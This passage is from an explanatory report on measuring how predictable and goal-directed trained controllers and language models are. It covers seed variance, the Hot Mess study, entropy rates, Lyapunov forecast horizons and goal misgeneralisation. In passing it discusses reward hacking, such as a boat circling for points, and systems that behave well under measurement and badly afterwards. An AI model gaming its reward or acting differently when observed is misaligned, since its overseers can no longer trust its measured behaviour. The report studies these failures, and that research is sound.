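V = average over s of D( π⁽¹⁾(· | s), π⁽²⁾(· | s) )

D is a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A training method that always returned the same useless policy would get a perfect V of zero, so Hussing and colleagues also require high reward.

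They also propose a way to make the runs' policies more similar. In the policies they analyse, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the policy's estimate of the future reward after that action and α sets how random the choice is. They prove that if two runs' estimates never differ by more than κα, the divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. Raising α where the estimates are unreliable therefore keeps the policies similar. Because one run has no access to another's estimates, their method, QED, trains two estimators inside each run and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute for the disagreement between runs.

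QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold with comparable reward. Reducing it to its lowest level lowered the reward by roughly 5% with one underlying algorithm and by over 10% with another. Added randomness could make policies look alike on this measure without changing what they mainly do, so Hussing and colleagues also compared the actions directly and found that they had moved closer together. This makes the outcome of training easier to forecast, but not necessarily any single policy, which the extra randomness might make harder to forecast.

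Whether a controller works at all can depend on the training run that produced it. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some runs on a peg-insertion task produced policies that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation, but it needed precise timing and was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers trained several policies, tested each with noise added to its actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often. An assessment therefore applies only to the trained parameters tested, so the assessor has to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the controller.

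Retraining also makes it harder to show that a new reward has fixed a problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards using three training runs each. One behavioural measure ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 under one reward and from +0.063 to +0.110 under the other, so either reward could have looked better if each had been trained only once.

Cowling did both kinds of repeat on his physical arm. In twelve cases, he tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten ball positions. The number of successes differed by 2 on average between the two tests, and the outcome changed at 40 of the 120 positions, close to the 44 expected by chance. For two of the four kinds of policy, he found no difference between seeds beyond this noise, though the study would have missed small differences. Seeds did differ for another kind, SmolVLA. Its four seeds, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, succeeded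 1, 3, 4 and 7 times out of ten, mainly because the arm failed to start 8, 7, 4 and 0 times.

Even a large gap between two sets of repeated attempts can be due to chance. One Diffusion Policy model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, then in two of ten six days later. Cowling calculates that two tests of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. His results come from one task on one robot arm, and he knew which policy was running when he scored the attempts.

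### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the bias–variance split to study whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested language models that were current in mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. None of these models was controlling a physical machine, so the findings are at most a hypothesis about robots.

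| Task | What the model had to do | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Probability placed on wrong answers |
| SWE-bench | Repair faults in real software | Automatic tests that the repaired software failed |
| Model-written evaluations | Answer questions on safety, such as whether it would accept disconnection | Departure from the desired answer |
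| Synthetic optimiser (small networks trained for the study) | Move a point step by step to the minimum of a function | Distance from the minimum |

For the language models, they collected at least 30 samples per question, calculated bias² and variance for each question, and added up the results:

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) ÷ (sum of the errors)

This is the same quantity as the variance share. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main figures use a version based on divergences between probabilities, and squared errors gave similar patterns. On SWE-bench, each automatic test is pass or fail, so the share for a single test is again its pass rate. A high overall share on SWE-bench means that most failures were on tests the model sometimes passed.

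Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that, across the tasks and models, the variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, which could explain the difference, so the researchers compared answers to the same question, separating those above the median length from those below it. The longer answers had a much higher variance share, although their accuracy was about the same.

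This comparison controls for differences between questions, but a model may still reason for longer because it is already confused. Consistent with that explanation, raising the models' reasoning allowance slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning that a model produces on its own seems to be a warning sign, but shortening it wouldn't necessarily help.

Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were more scattered, though this trend was noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became more scattered with size in the Gemma3 family, but not in the Llama3 family.

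The synthetic optimiser is the closest of these experiments to a controller, since the network repeatedly reads a position and chooses the next step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so scatter made up more of the remaining error. But the networks always chose their most probable output, so repeated runs from one starting point should have been identical. The scatter came from using 4,096 different starting points. The experiment therefore measured variation between situations rather than variation across repeats of the same situation.

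Hägele and colleagues also divide the bias itself into two parts:

bias = (training objective − intended objective) + (average behaviour − training objective)

Suppose a misplaced marker makes controller A's reward highest for stopping 1.5 metres past the line, and the controller has learned to stop 2.0 metres past it. Then 1.5 metres of its bias come from the reward and 0.5 from imperfect learning. The two parts can also offset each other. If the reward were highest for stopping at 2.5 metres, imperfect learning would contribute −0.5 metres. Repeating the situation shows only the total bias, so separating the parts requires inspecting the reward.

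Hägele and colleagues believe the objective in their own tasks had no serious fault, so their study provides little evidence about systems with a misspecified reward, like the boat that circled for points. They expect that where the objective is poor, the bias it causes will come to dominate as models improve, because better learning reduces all other error. They therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, even though they found so much scattered error.

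### What the critics dispute

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online essay, objects that a high variance share can accompany a tiny error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 could be extremely capable, even though nearly all of its error is scattered. Conversely, a broken program that always gives the same output is perfectly consistent. The researchers accept that their measure is relative, and reply that they chose it to study the type of error separately from its amount. Both points are right. A controller that stops on the line on average, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, has a variance share of 100% despite its small error, so it helps to report the bias and the variance in their own units next to the share.

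The essay also notes that bias can come from inability. The small networks in the synthetic experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the path to the minimum, not because they were heading somewhere else. One of the researchers questioned what this distinction meant and argued that measured trends across model sizes are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The distinction does matter for diagnosing a controller. Controller A might overrun because it learned to stop at the wrong place or because its brakes are weak, and the repeats would look the same either way.

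Much of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used for the variance share. In ordinary language, incoherent behaviour undermines itself or serves no purpose, but the study measured only whether errors were consistent across samples. A robot that competently drives down a different wrong aisle on each run would have a high variance share without being incoherent in the ordinary sense. In a reply under the essay, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise one. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its revised summary describes the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

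The two sides still disagree about how to weigh the evidence on size. The researchers note that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of their three settings: the synthetic experiment and a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The third setting, which used actual language models, gave mixed results. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about size, but their objections apply much less to the finding on length.

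Randomness is also sometimes the best strategy, as one commenter on the essay points out. A rock-paper-scissors player who never varies will lose to anyone who notices. A security robot may patrol in a random order so that intruders cannot plan around it. If the assessor measured error by route, this robot would look badly scattered. Measuring how long each door goes unchecked would be fairer, because the owners care about that.

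The essay's remaining objection is that the study omits systems that behave well during measurement and badly later. The researchers reply that such a system would count as biased because it reliably produces an outcome nobody wanted. That holds only if the repeats include the conditions under which the system misbehaves.

### Averages over situations can hide a trigger

A *trigger* is a condition that always, or almost always, makes a controller fail. Suppose controller C always stops 2 metres short of the line on a dry floor and 2 metres past it on a wet one, and half the test runs take place on each. Across all runs, the average stopping point is on the line, the variance is 4 and the variance share is 100%, exactly as for controller B. Once the assessor separates wet runs from dry ones, the variance within each group is zero, so C's stopping point is completely predictable from whether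 the floor is wet or dry.

Calculating the split for each situation and then adding up the results, as Hägele and colleagues do, avoids this mistake, but the total can still mislead. For example, a controller might have no bias and a variance of 1 in each of nineteen situations, and overrun by exactly 2 metres every time in a twentieth. The variances sum to 19 and the mean squared errors to 23, so variance's share of the error is 83%. The controller looks mostly scattered, and the total hides the one situation where it always fails. The results for each situation therefore have to be reported as well, preferably sorted by the size of the consistent error.

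An assessor can hold fixed only the conditions they know about. In the Hot Mess study, the 30 samples for each GPQA or MMLU question used ten sets of example questions, with three samples per set. If one set reliably led a model to a particular wrong answer, that error would count as scatter, and three samples per set are too few to show whether this happened.

Cowling retested, on a physical arm, five of the Diffusion Policy models that hardly ever started. The arm started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and in 16 of 50 in bright light. Without a record of the lighting, those 18 starts would have looked like random exceptions. Light was only part of the explanation, since the arm still failed to start in most of the bright runs. Cowling could find its effect only because he had measured the light level for every block of tests.

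## Measuring how far ahead the controller's path can be predicted

After the assessor has grouped runs by wet or dry floor and bright or dim light, the controller's path usually still varies within each group, because of randomness or sensitivity to small differences. For randomness, the entropy rate measures how much uncertainty each step adds, even for an observer who knows the present state exactly. For sensitivity, the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small error about the present state grows.

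### The entropy rate

Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits. If the next step has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a robot turns left or right at every junction. If both turns are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit per junction. If it turns left 95% of the time, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. An observer who always predicts "left" would be right at ten junctions in a row 60% of the time in the second case, but only about once in a thousand attempts in the first.

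The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next state, per step, given the states so far. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the present one and the action, which simplifies the calculation. For each state x, they take the entropy of the next state y, and then average over the states according to how often the controller visits them:

l(x) = −Σ P(x, y) log P(x, y), summed over y

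entropy rate = average of l(x) over the states visited

If the two robots reach a junction on only one step in ten and drive straight otherwise, their entropy rates are 0.1 and 0.029 bits per step. A controller can therefore lower its entropy rate by choosing less randomly or by avoiding places where the world itself is random.

### Trading reward for a lower entropy rate

In Predictability-Aware RL, the training method that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose, the controller learns to maximise

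expected total reward − k × entropy rate

where k sets the price of unpredictability. One difficulty is that l(x) depends on the policy, which changes throughout training. They therefore replace it with the entropy of the world's response to each action, which leaves out any randomness in the policy's own choice. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this substitute also minimises the true entropy rate.

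In practice, a neural network learns to predict the next state, and training penalises actions whose results the network predicts badly. The reported entropy rates for continuous tasks are averages of the logarithm of the squared prediction error. They can be negative and are mainly useful for comparing controllers. A drop of 2 means the typical error shrank by a factor of about 2.7.

Two small grid worlds show what the penalty does. In one, the robot can switch off some moving obstacles, but doing so reduces its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. In the other, much of the floor is slippery and spins the robot in a random direction with probability 0.35, but a dry path leads around it. Controllers trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, left the obstacles running and crossed the slippery floor. The predictability-aware controllers consistently switched the obstacles off and took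 the dry path.

On a simulated highway, the entropy penalty made cars slow down and stop overtaking. Average speed fell from 5.62 with ordinary PPO to 5.05 with k = 1, and runs lasted 29.6 steps instead of 24.4. Total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because the runs were longer, although reward per step fell. The penalty evidently does not always discourage dangerous driving, since on a roundabout it made cars keep up a constant high speed. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, so the cars got through it as fast as possible.

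Tests on three simulated walking robots show that more predictable behaviour can come with lower reward. Each entry gives the average reward, then the entropy rate, for policies run without random choices.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | k = 0.05 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145; 0.74 | 3,414; −0.16 | 1,212; −1.98 |
| Ant | 3,014; 0.52 | 3,185; 0.27 | 1,218; −6.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,193; 0.82 | 5,116; 0.27 | 4,463; −0.97 |

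A small penalty did not clearly reduce reward. The apparent gains for Walker and Ant are well within the variation between runs, since the standard deviations all exceed 1,000 points. The larger penalty reduced both robots' reward by about 60%. With k = 0.5, the Ant lasted 986 of 1,000 steps on average, up from 808, but earned only 1.2 points per step instead of 3.7, so it seems to have become predictable largely by doing less.

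An agent that exactly repeats a useless loop has an entropy rate of zero, the best possible score, so the boat that circled for points could score very well. Raising k also favours such loops, because it reduces the relative weight of the task reward. A measure of task success should therefore accompany the entropy rate.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises entropy in the sequence of actions. A second network predicts each action, and the controller gets a small extra reward when the prediction is good. On all six simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each, the resulting controllers outscored SAC, the algorithm the method builds on (479 against 317 on humanoid walking, for example). This may be because regular motion is a good way to walk. The penalty was also very light, with a weight of 0.00001 on five of the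 six tasks.

But the second network sees the state after the action as well as the one before it, so it reconstructs actions rather than forecasting them. A good score shows that the gait is regular, but a bystander might still be unable to tell what comes next. You and colleagues also round the recorded trajectories to one decimal place and compress them with bzip2, a common compression program. Repetitive motion gives smaller files, and any assessor could copy this check. On one task, raising the weight of the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01 halved the file size.

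### The forecast horizon

To measure sensitivity, start two copies of the same system a tiny distance d₀ apart and record the distance dₜ between them after t steps. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is

λ = (1/t) ln(dₜ / d₀), in the limit of tiny d₀ and then of large t

If λ is negative, nearby paths converge. If it is positive, the distance grows roughly as d₀ × exp(λt) for as long as it remains small. Rearranging this gives the number of steps before a forecast becomes too inaccurate to use:

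forecast horizon = ln(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error) ÷ λ

Suppose λ is 0.05 per step, the sensors measure the state to within 0.0001, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches 0.1. The error can grow a thousandfold before then, so the horizon is ln(1,000) ÷ 0.05, or about 138 steps. Sensors ten times more accurate would add only ln(10) ÷ 0.05, or about 46 steps. Halving λ would double the horizon to 276 steps, so changing the controller can achieve more than improving the sensors. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity to small initial errors in 1963 in a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, and that it limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however accurate the initial data are.

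Some authors instead quote only the *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, which would be 20 steps here. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe it as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. That is too pessimistic for an observer with good sensors, because an error grows only 2.7-fold in that time. A claim about the horizon should state the initial error and the acceptable error as well as the exponent.

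A system with several state variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which a small difference can grow or shrink. Their sum determines whether the volume of a small cloud of starting states grows or shrinks. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the cloud stretches in some directions while its volume shrinks. Paths then separate exponentially but stay within a limited region, and the motion is *chaotic*. A chaotic walking robot may stay upright indefinitely even though nobody can predict which foot will be forward a minute from now.

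The exponent can also vary from place to place. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate it over a fixed number of steps T from each starting point on a map. Ridges of high values mark places where two neighbouring starts lead to different outcomes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. If σ is the highest value anywhere in a region, then an initial error smaller than

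δ = ε × exp(−σT)

stays below ε after T steps. With σ = 0.05, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the assessor would have to know the starting state to within about 0.0007. This guarantee requires the exponent at every point, whereas their algorithm estimates it from neighbouring points on a grid, so in practice the result is an estimate.

Low sensitivity can mean that the controller reliably gets stuck, so it helps to check what the paths converge to. Nasir and Zenati do this by starting many runs at random places and counting where they end. A cluster of endpoints away from the goal suggests a trap or a useless cycle, and new runs started inside the cluster show how often the controller escapes.

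### Chaos in trained controllers

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents in controllers trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Unlike the other two algorithms, Dreamer V3 learns a model of the world and uses it to predict future states. The seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. Three were simple (moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it). In three others, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and in the last, a cheetah had to run. The physics was deterministic in all seven tasks.

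Young and Pugeault trained three controllers for every combination of task and algorithm. They started from 20 initial states, displaced each by 0.0001 and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps they shrank the displacements back to a standard size, because a displacement that has grown as large as the whole region of motion can't keep growing exponentially.

They also tested a controller that took no action. Its maximal exponent was zero in every task, so a small displacement neither grew nor shrank exponentially. The chaos they found with the trained controllers therefore came from their actions. Without this baseline, an assessor could blame the controller for sensitivity that the machine would have had anyway.

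SAC and TD3 produced converging paths in the three simple tasks, but all three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the standing, walking and running tasks. The reward probably explains much of this difference. Balancing a pole at a fixed place earns a high reward only if the whole system settles there. By contrast, the standard reward for a walking humanoid covers only the height, angle and speed of its torso, as Young and Pugeault point out in their later work. Training therefore doesn't reward the controller for correcting differences in how the limbs move, so those differences can grow.

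In one test, a SAC controller made the walker walk from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards varied significantly even though the controller did well on average. An assessor who repeated this test without controlling the angle so finely would record errors that varied from run to run and might blame random noise, although the simulation contained none.

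Reward can also stay steady while the motion is chaotic. Young and Pugeault calculated a separate exponent for the sequence of rewards. For Dreamer V3 on the pole-balancing task, this exponent was negative, while the exponent for the state was positive. Small displacements hardly affected the reward in the long run, but the cart and pole kept moving around within a high-reward region without settling. The scores alone would make this controller look completely reliable, but they wouldn't help someone reaching past the cart predict where it would be.

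### Training for steadier motion

Young and Pugeault then tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer V3 learns. Its world model is partly random, so three predictions of the future from the same state differ. They added the variance between these predictions to the training loss, so that training would favour actions after which the predictions stay close together. Each horizon below, calculated from Young and Pugeault's exponents, is the time an error takes to grow a thousandfold.

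| Task | Exponent, before → after | Horizon in steps, before → after | Reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 212 → no limit | 870 → 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 277 → 299 | 979 → 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 464 → 294 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker standing | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 41 → 106 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker walking | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 43 → 49 | 949 → 951 |
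| Walker running | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 51 → 62 | 646 → 698 |
| Cheetah running | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 205 → 244 | 738 → 675 |

The method removed the chaos in one task and made a large difference in another. In the walking task, it extended the forecast by only six steps. In the swing-up task, sensitivity increased, although the reward improved. When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations in six of the tasks, the modified controllers did better than the originals in four and about the same in two. The method seems more useful for maintaining performance with noisy sensors than for extending forecasts.

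Their second method had much larger effects. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, start with a fully trained controller, run it from 128 starting states and keep the trajectory that earned the most reward. They then continue training with a new reward that ignores the task. At each step, they find the point on the saved trajectory closest to the present observation and reward the controller for landing near the point that follows it:

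reward = 1 ÷ [(κ × distance)² + 1]

The reward is 1 for landing exactly on that point and falls smoothly with distance from it, at a rate set by κ. The distance includes everything the controller observes, so the controller is now rewarded for correcting its limbs as well as its torso.

For SAC, this cut the exponents by factors of about 8 to 56 on six walker and humanoid tasks without a clear loss of reward. On humanoid walking, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, so a small difference takes about 2,000 steps to grow a thousandfold instead of 36. The change might also prevent falls. In one pair of runs from the same start, the original controller fell and the retrained one stayed upright.

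In Young and Pugeault's figures, the largest reduction in PPO's exponents was about threefold, and on one task the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, although they say that exponents fell by about a factor of ten for PPO too. PPO also failed to learn the humanoid tasks. On the walking task, its humanoid earned 28 of a possible 1,000 points and had an exponent of 0.0117. That gives it a horizon of about 590 steps, sixteen times that of the SAC humanoid, which could walk.

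The method also reproduces any flaws in the saved trajectory. If the original reward favours an undesirable strategy, the highest-scoring run will probably be the clearest example of that strategy, and the extra training will make the controller return to it after every disturbance. The assessor should therefore check the saved run against the intended task first. Young and Pugeault add that the controller may not converge if it starts far from the saved trajectory or if its observations omit important parts of the state. All of these results come from simulation, with three training runs per controller.

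### Telling randomness from sensitivity

A deterministic controller in a deterministic world has an entropy rate of zero, but its Lyapunov exponent can still be positive, as it was for the walkers, because the exponent applies to an observer who knows the present state only approximately. With an exponent of 0.05, this observer loses 0.05 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.07, bits of precision per step and needs new measurements to make up the loss.

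A path can also have a high entropy rate and still be predictable far ahead. Suppose random bumps push a robot sideways by about 1 centimetre (standard deviation) at every step, and the robot halves its distance from the line before each new bump. Its entropy rate is well above that of an undisturbed robot, but its distance from the line does not build up. The long-run standard deviation of that distance is 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.25), or about 1.15 centimetres, so a forecast that the robot will be near the line is almost as good for the thousandth step as for the second.

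The difference can be less clear in published results, because the reported entropy rate is often a measure of forecasting error. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested DDPG, which learns deterministic policies, on the HalfCheetah. It had an entropy rate of 3.84, while a predictability-aware version of SAC scored −0.02 with similar reward. The simulator adds no randomness once the action is fixed, so DDPG's high figure must reflect how badly the forecasting network predicted its motion. By this measure, the typical error was about seven times larger for DDPG than for the SAC version. This is useful, but it describes only one forecaster, and a better one might predict DDPG's motion well.

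With a simulator, an assessor can separate the two causes directly:

1. Restore exactly the same state twice, let the policy run freely, and compare the paths. Any difference comes from randomness.
2. Give both copies the same random numbers, displace one of them very slightly, and plot the logarithm of the distance between them against time. A straight rising line indicates sensitivity, and its slope is the exponent.
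3. Make the displacement ten times smaller. If sensitivity limits the forecast, the paths will stay together for an extra ln(10) ÷ λ steps. If randomness limits it, then in ordinary runs with independent random numbers the smaller displacement will make hardly any difference.

Nobody can restore a physical robot's state exactly, but the way the gap between repeated runs grows can still help distinguish random disturbances from chaos. Independent random bumps of 1 centimetre per step that the robot doesn't correct typically add up to a drift of 10 centimetres after 100 steps and 20 after 400. A chaotic difference instead keeps doubling at regular intervals until it reaches the limits of the motion.

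### Forecasting past the horizon

An observer who can no longer forecast the path may still be able to forecast averages. The *logistic map* is a one-line rule that Rudd-Jones and colleagues use to illustrate this:

xₜ₊₁ = m × xₜ × (1 − xₜ)

The logistic map replaces x with mx(1 − x) at each step. With m = 4 and x between 0 and 1, small differences double at each step on average, so an error of 0.0001 reaches 0.1 in about ten steps. Yet from almost any starting value, x is below 0.25 in one third of steps in the long run. Similarly, an assessor who can't predict where a cleaning robot will be in an hour may be able to predict how much of the hour it will spend near the stairs.

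Rudd-Jones and colleagues apply this idea to training. Ordinary methods learn the average future reward from each state, while *distributional* reinforcement learning learns the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities. They prove that the distributions Z from two nearby states s₁ and s₂ remain close under certain conditions:

distance between Z(s₁) and Z(s₂) ≤ K_R ÷ (1 − γK_P) × distance between s₁ and s₂

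Here K_R is how fast the reward can change with the state, K_P is how fast the probabilities of the next state can change with the state, and γ (below 1) is the weight on reward one step later. The bound holds only if γK_P is below 1. Noise in the world can keep K_P low even when individual paths separate quickly. If the world is chaotic and noiseless and the controller observes it perfectly, γK_P may be 1 or more, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

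One study compared a distributional algorithm, QRDQN, with its ordinary counterpart, DQN, on four chaotic systems. In two of these, including the logistic map, the controller could suppress the chaos by holding the system at a fixed point, and QRDQN's advantage was small or inconsistent. The advantage was clearer in the other two, where a swimmer had to reach a goal using currents whose chaos it could not suppress. PPO reached its final performance in about a fifth of the time either algorithm took. This work makes training in chaotic environments more stable, but it was not designed to make the resulting path easier to predict. The swimmer tasks also show that retraining has limits, because no policy can remove chaos in the current itself.

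### When an unpredictable path matters

A short horizon is a problem only when a person or machine needs more warning than it allows. If a walking robot takes 20 control steps per second and a person needs two seconds to get out of its way, the person needs a forecast 40 steps ahead. The walking controller trained with Dreamer V3 had a horizon of 43 steps for a thousandfold growth in error, which leaves almost no margin, and a person judging the robot's posture by eye would start with an error far larger than 0.0001. A monitoring system that measures the state every 10 steps and can stop the robot immediately needs a much shorter forecast. A second robot that plans its route around the first may need a longer one, because the forecast must cover the whole time their paths could cross.

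The forecast also has to predict the right quantity. Young and Pugeault's distances combine metres, radians and speeds in one number, but most bystanders care only about where the robot's body will be. If the legs move chaotically but the body always stays within half a metre of a marked path, people can stand safely beyond that distance. In a fenced cell that nobody enters, even a chaotic arm may be acceptable if it finishes the job and stays within its limits.

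You et al. give poker as an example of a task that requires unpredictability, and expect predictable motion to be most valuable where machines interact with people. Jarne Ornia et al. argue that robots with unpredictable paths are harder for people and other robots to coordinate with, but they do not claim that every controller should have a low entropy rate. Neither group tested its controllers with people nearby, and even a gait that repeats perfectly can surprise someone who has never seen it.

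## Changing the conditions to tell a wrong goal from lost competence

Repeated runs and forecast horizons describe a controller under test conditions. In use, it will eventually meet conditions that its training did not cover, such as a heavier load, a new floor or a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Researchers call this difference between training and use a *distribution shift*. After a shift, a controller can fail in two ways. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, even though the training reward was right. In a *capability failure*, it loses competence, and its behaviour no longer serves any goal well.

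A controller's score on its training reward helps distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward. The boat that circled for points scored highly, whereas a controller that pursues the wrong goal after a shift scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a controller can have both faults.

### What training leaves open

Suppose a game character earns a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" then earn the same reward in every training run. Which goal the controller learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm, and partly on chance. Even a perfect record over a million such runs would not show which goal it had learned.

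Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough that the controller's skills still work when conditions change, and some substitute goal must be correlated with the intended goal in training but diverge from it afterwards. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks. The researchers expect controllers to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

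A controller can also cause the shift itself by succeeding at its task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a grid world where it earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the world without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

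To find out what a controller has learned, the assessor has to separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training, by listing the features that always went together (position, colour, shape, route) and building situations in which they lead to different places. A language model may help with the list. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo some runs from a maze in which the cheese was always near one corner. In 80% of their queries, it pointed out that the runs did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

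Some changes don't show which goal a controller is pursuing. If the coin lies halfway along the only route to the right-hand end, a controller heading for the end will collect it anyway. Only levels that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls *distinguishing* provide evidence about the goal. In these levels, a policy that is ideal for the substitute goal can fall well short of the best possible score on the intended one.

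### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran this test on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents from several independent training runs did the same.

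In a second experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but it still relied partly on location unless the region was quite large.

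In a third experiment, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position played no part. The researchers then made it choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape by offering it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The training reward is compatible with wanting the mouse to reach either lines or yellow things, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The mouse has the wrong goal if they cared about lines, but it generalised correctly if they cared about yellow things.

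The fourth experiment used a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it held. The substitute goal, collecting keys, had been a means to the intended goal of opening chests, but collecting every key no longer helped.

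### Counting the two failures separately

Langosco and colleagues count a capability failure when the CoinRun agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. They count a goal failure when it reaches the end without the coin. But they counted capability failures in the training environment and goal failures in the levels with the coin moved, so their count of capability failures would miss an agent that lost its competence only when the coin was moved. An assessor should sort every run in the changed environment by whether the agent reached the intended goal, the substitute, or neither.

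The counts also need a baseline, because a controller that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a trivial program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin. The paper promotes a product of the researchers' company, but the need for a baseline doesn't depend on that product.

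As a baseline that allows for skill, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would collect the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

Goal failures became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they did so more often. The share needed varies between environments, so 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds modelled on these experiments. Ordinary training needed about 1% in a maze where the cheese normally lay on a dish, but about 10% in the corner maze and the maze with keys and chests.

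They also prove why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a policy scores 1 everywhere except in the distinguishing levels, where it scores 0. If those levels make up 2% of training, the policy's average is 0.98, so any training method that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score could settle on it. Methods that concentrate training on the levels where the agent falls furthest below the best achievable score did better in most of their tests. In the corner maze, a 1% share was enough for all of these methods.

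### Agent or device?

The three-way count requires the assessor to guess the substitute goal in advance. Langosco and colleagues offer a more general definition, based on a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can explain a trajectory as the work of an *agent*, which chooses its moves to achieve some goal, or of a *device*, which follows a fixed table that maps what it senses to what it does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" and the rule "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

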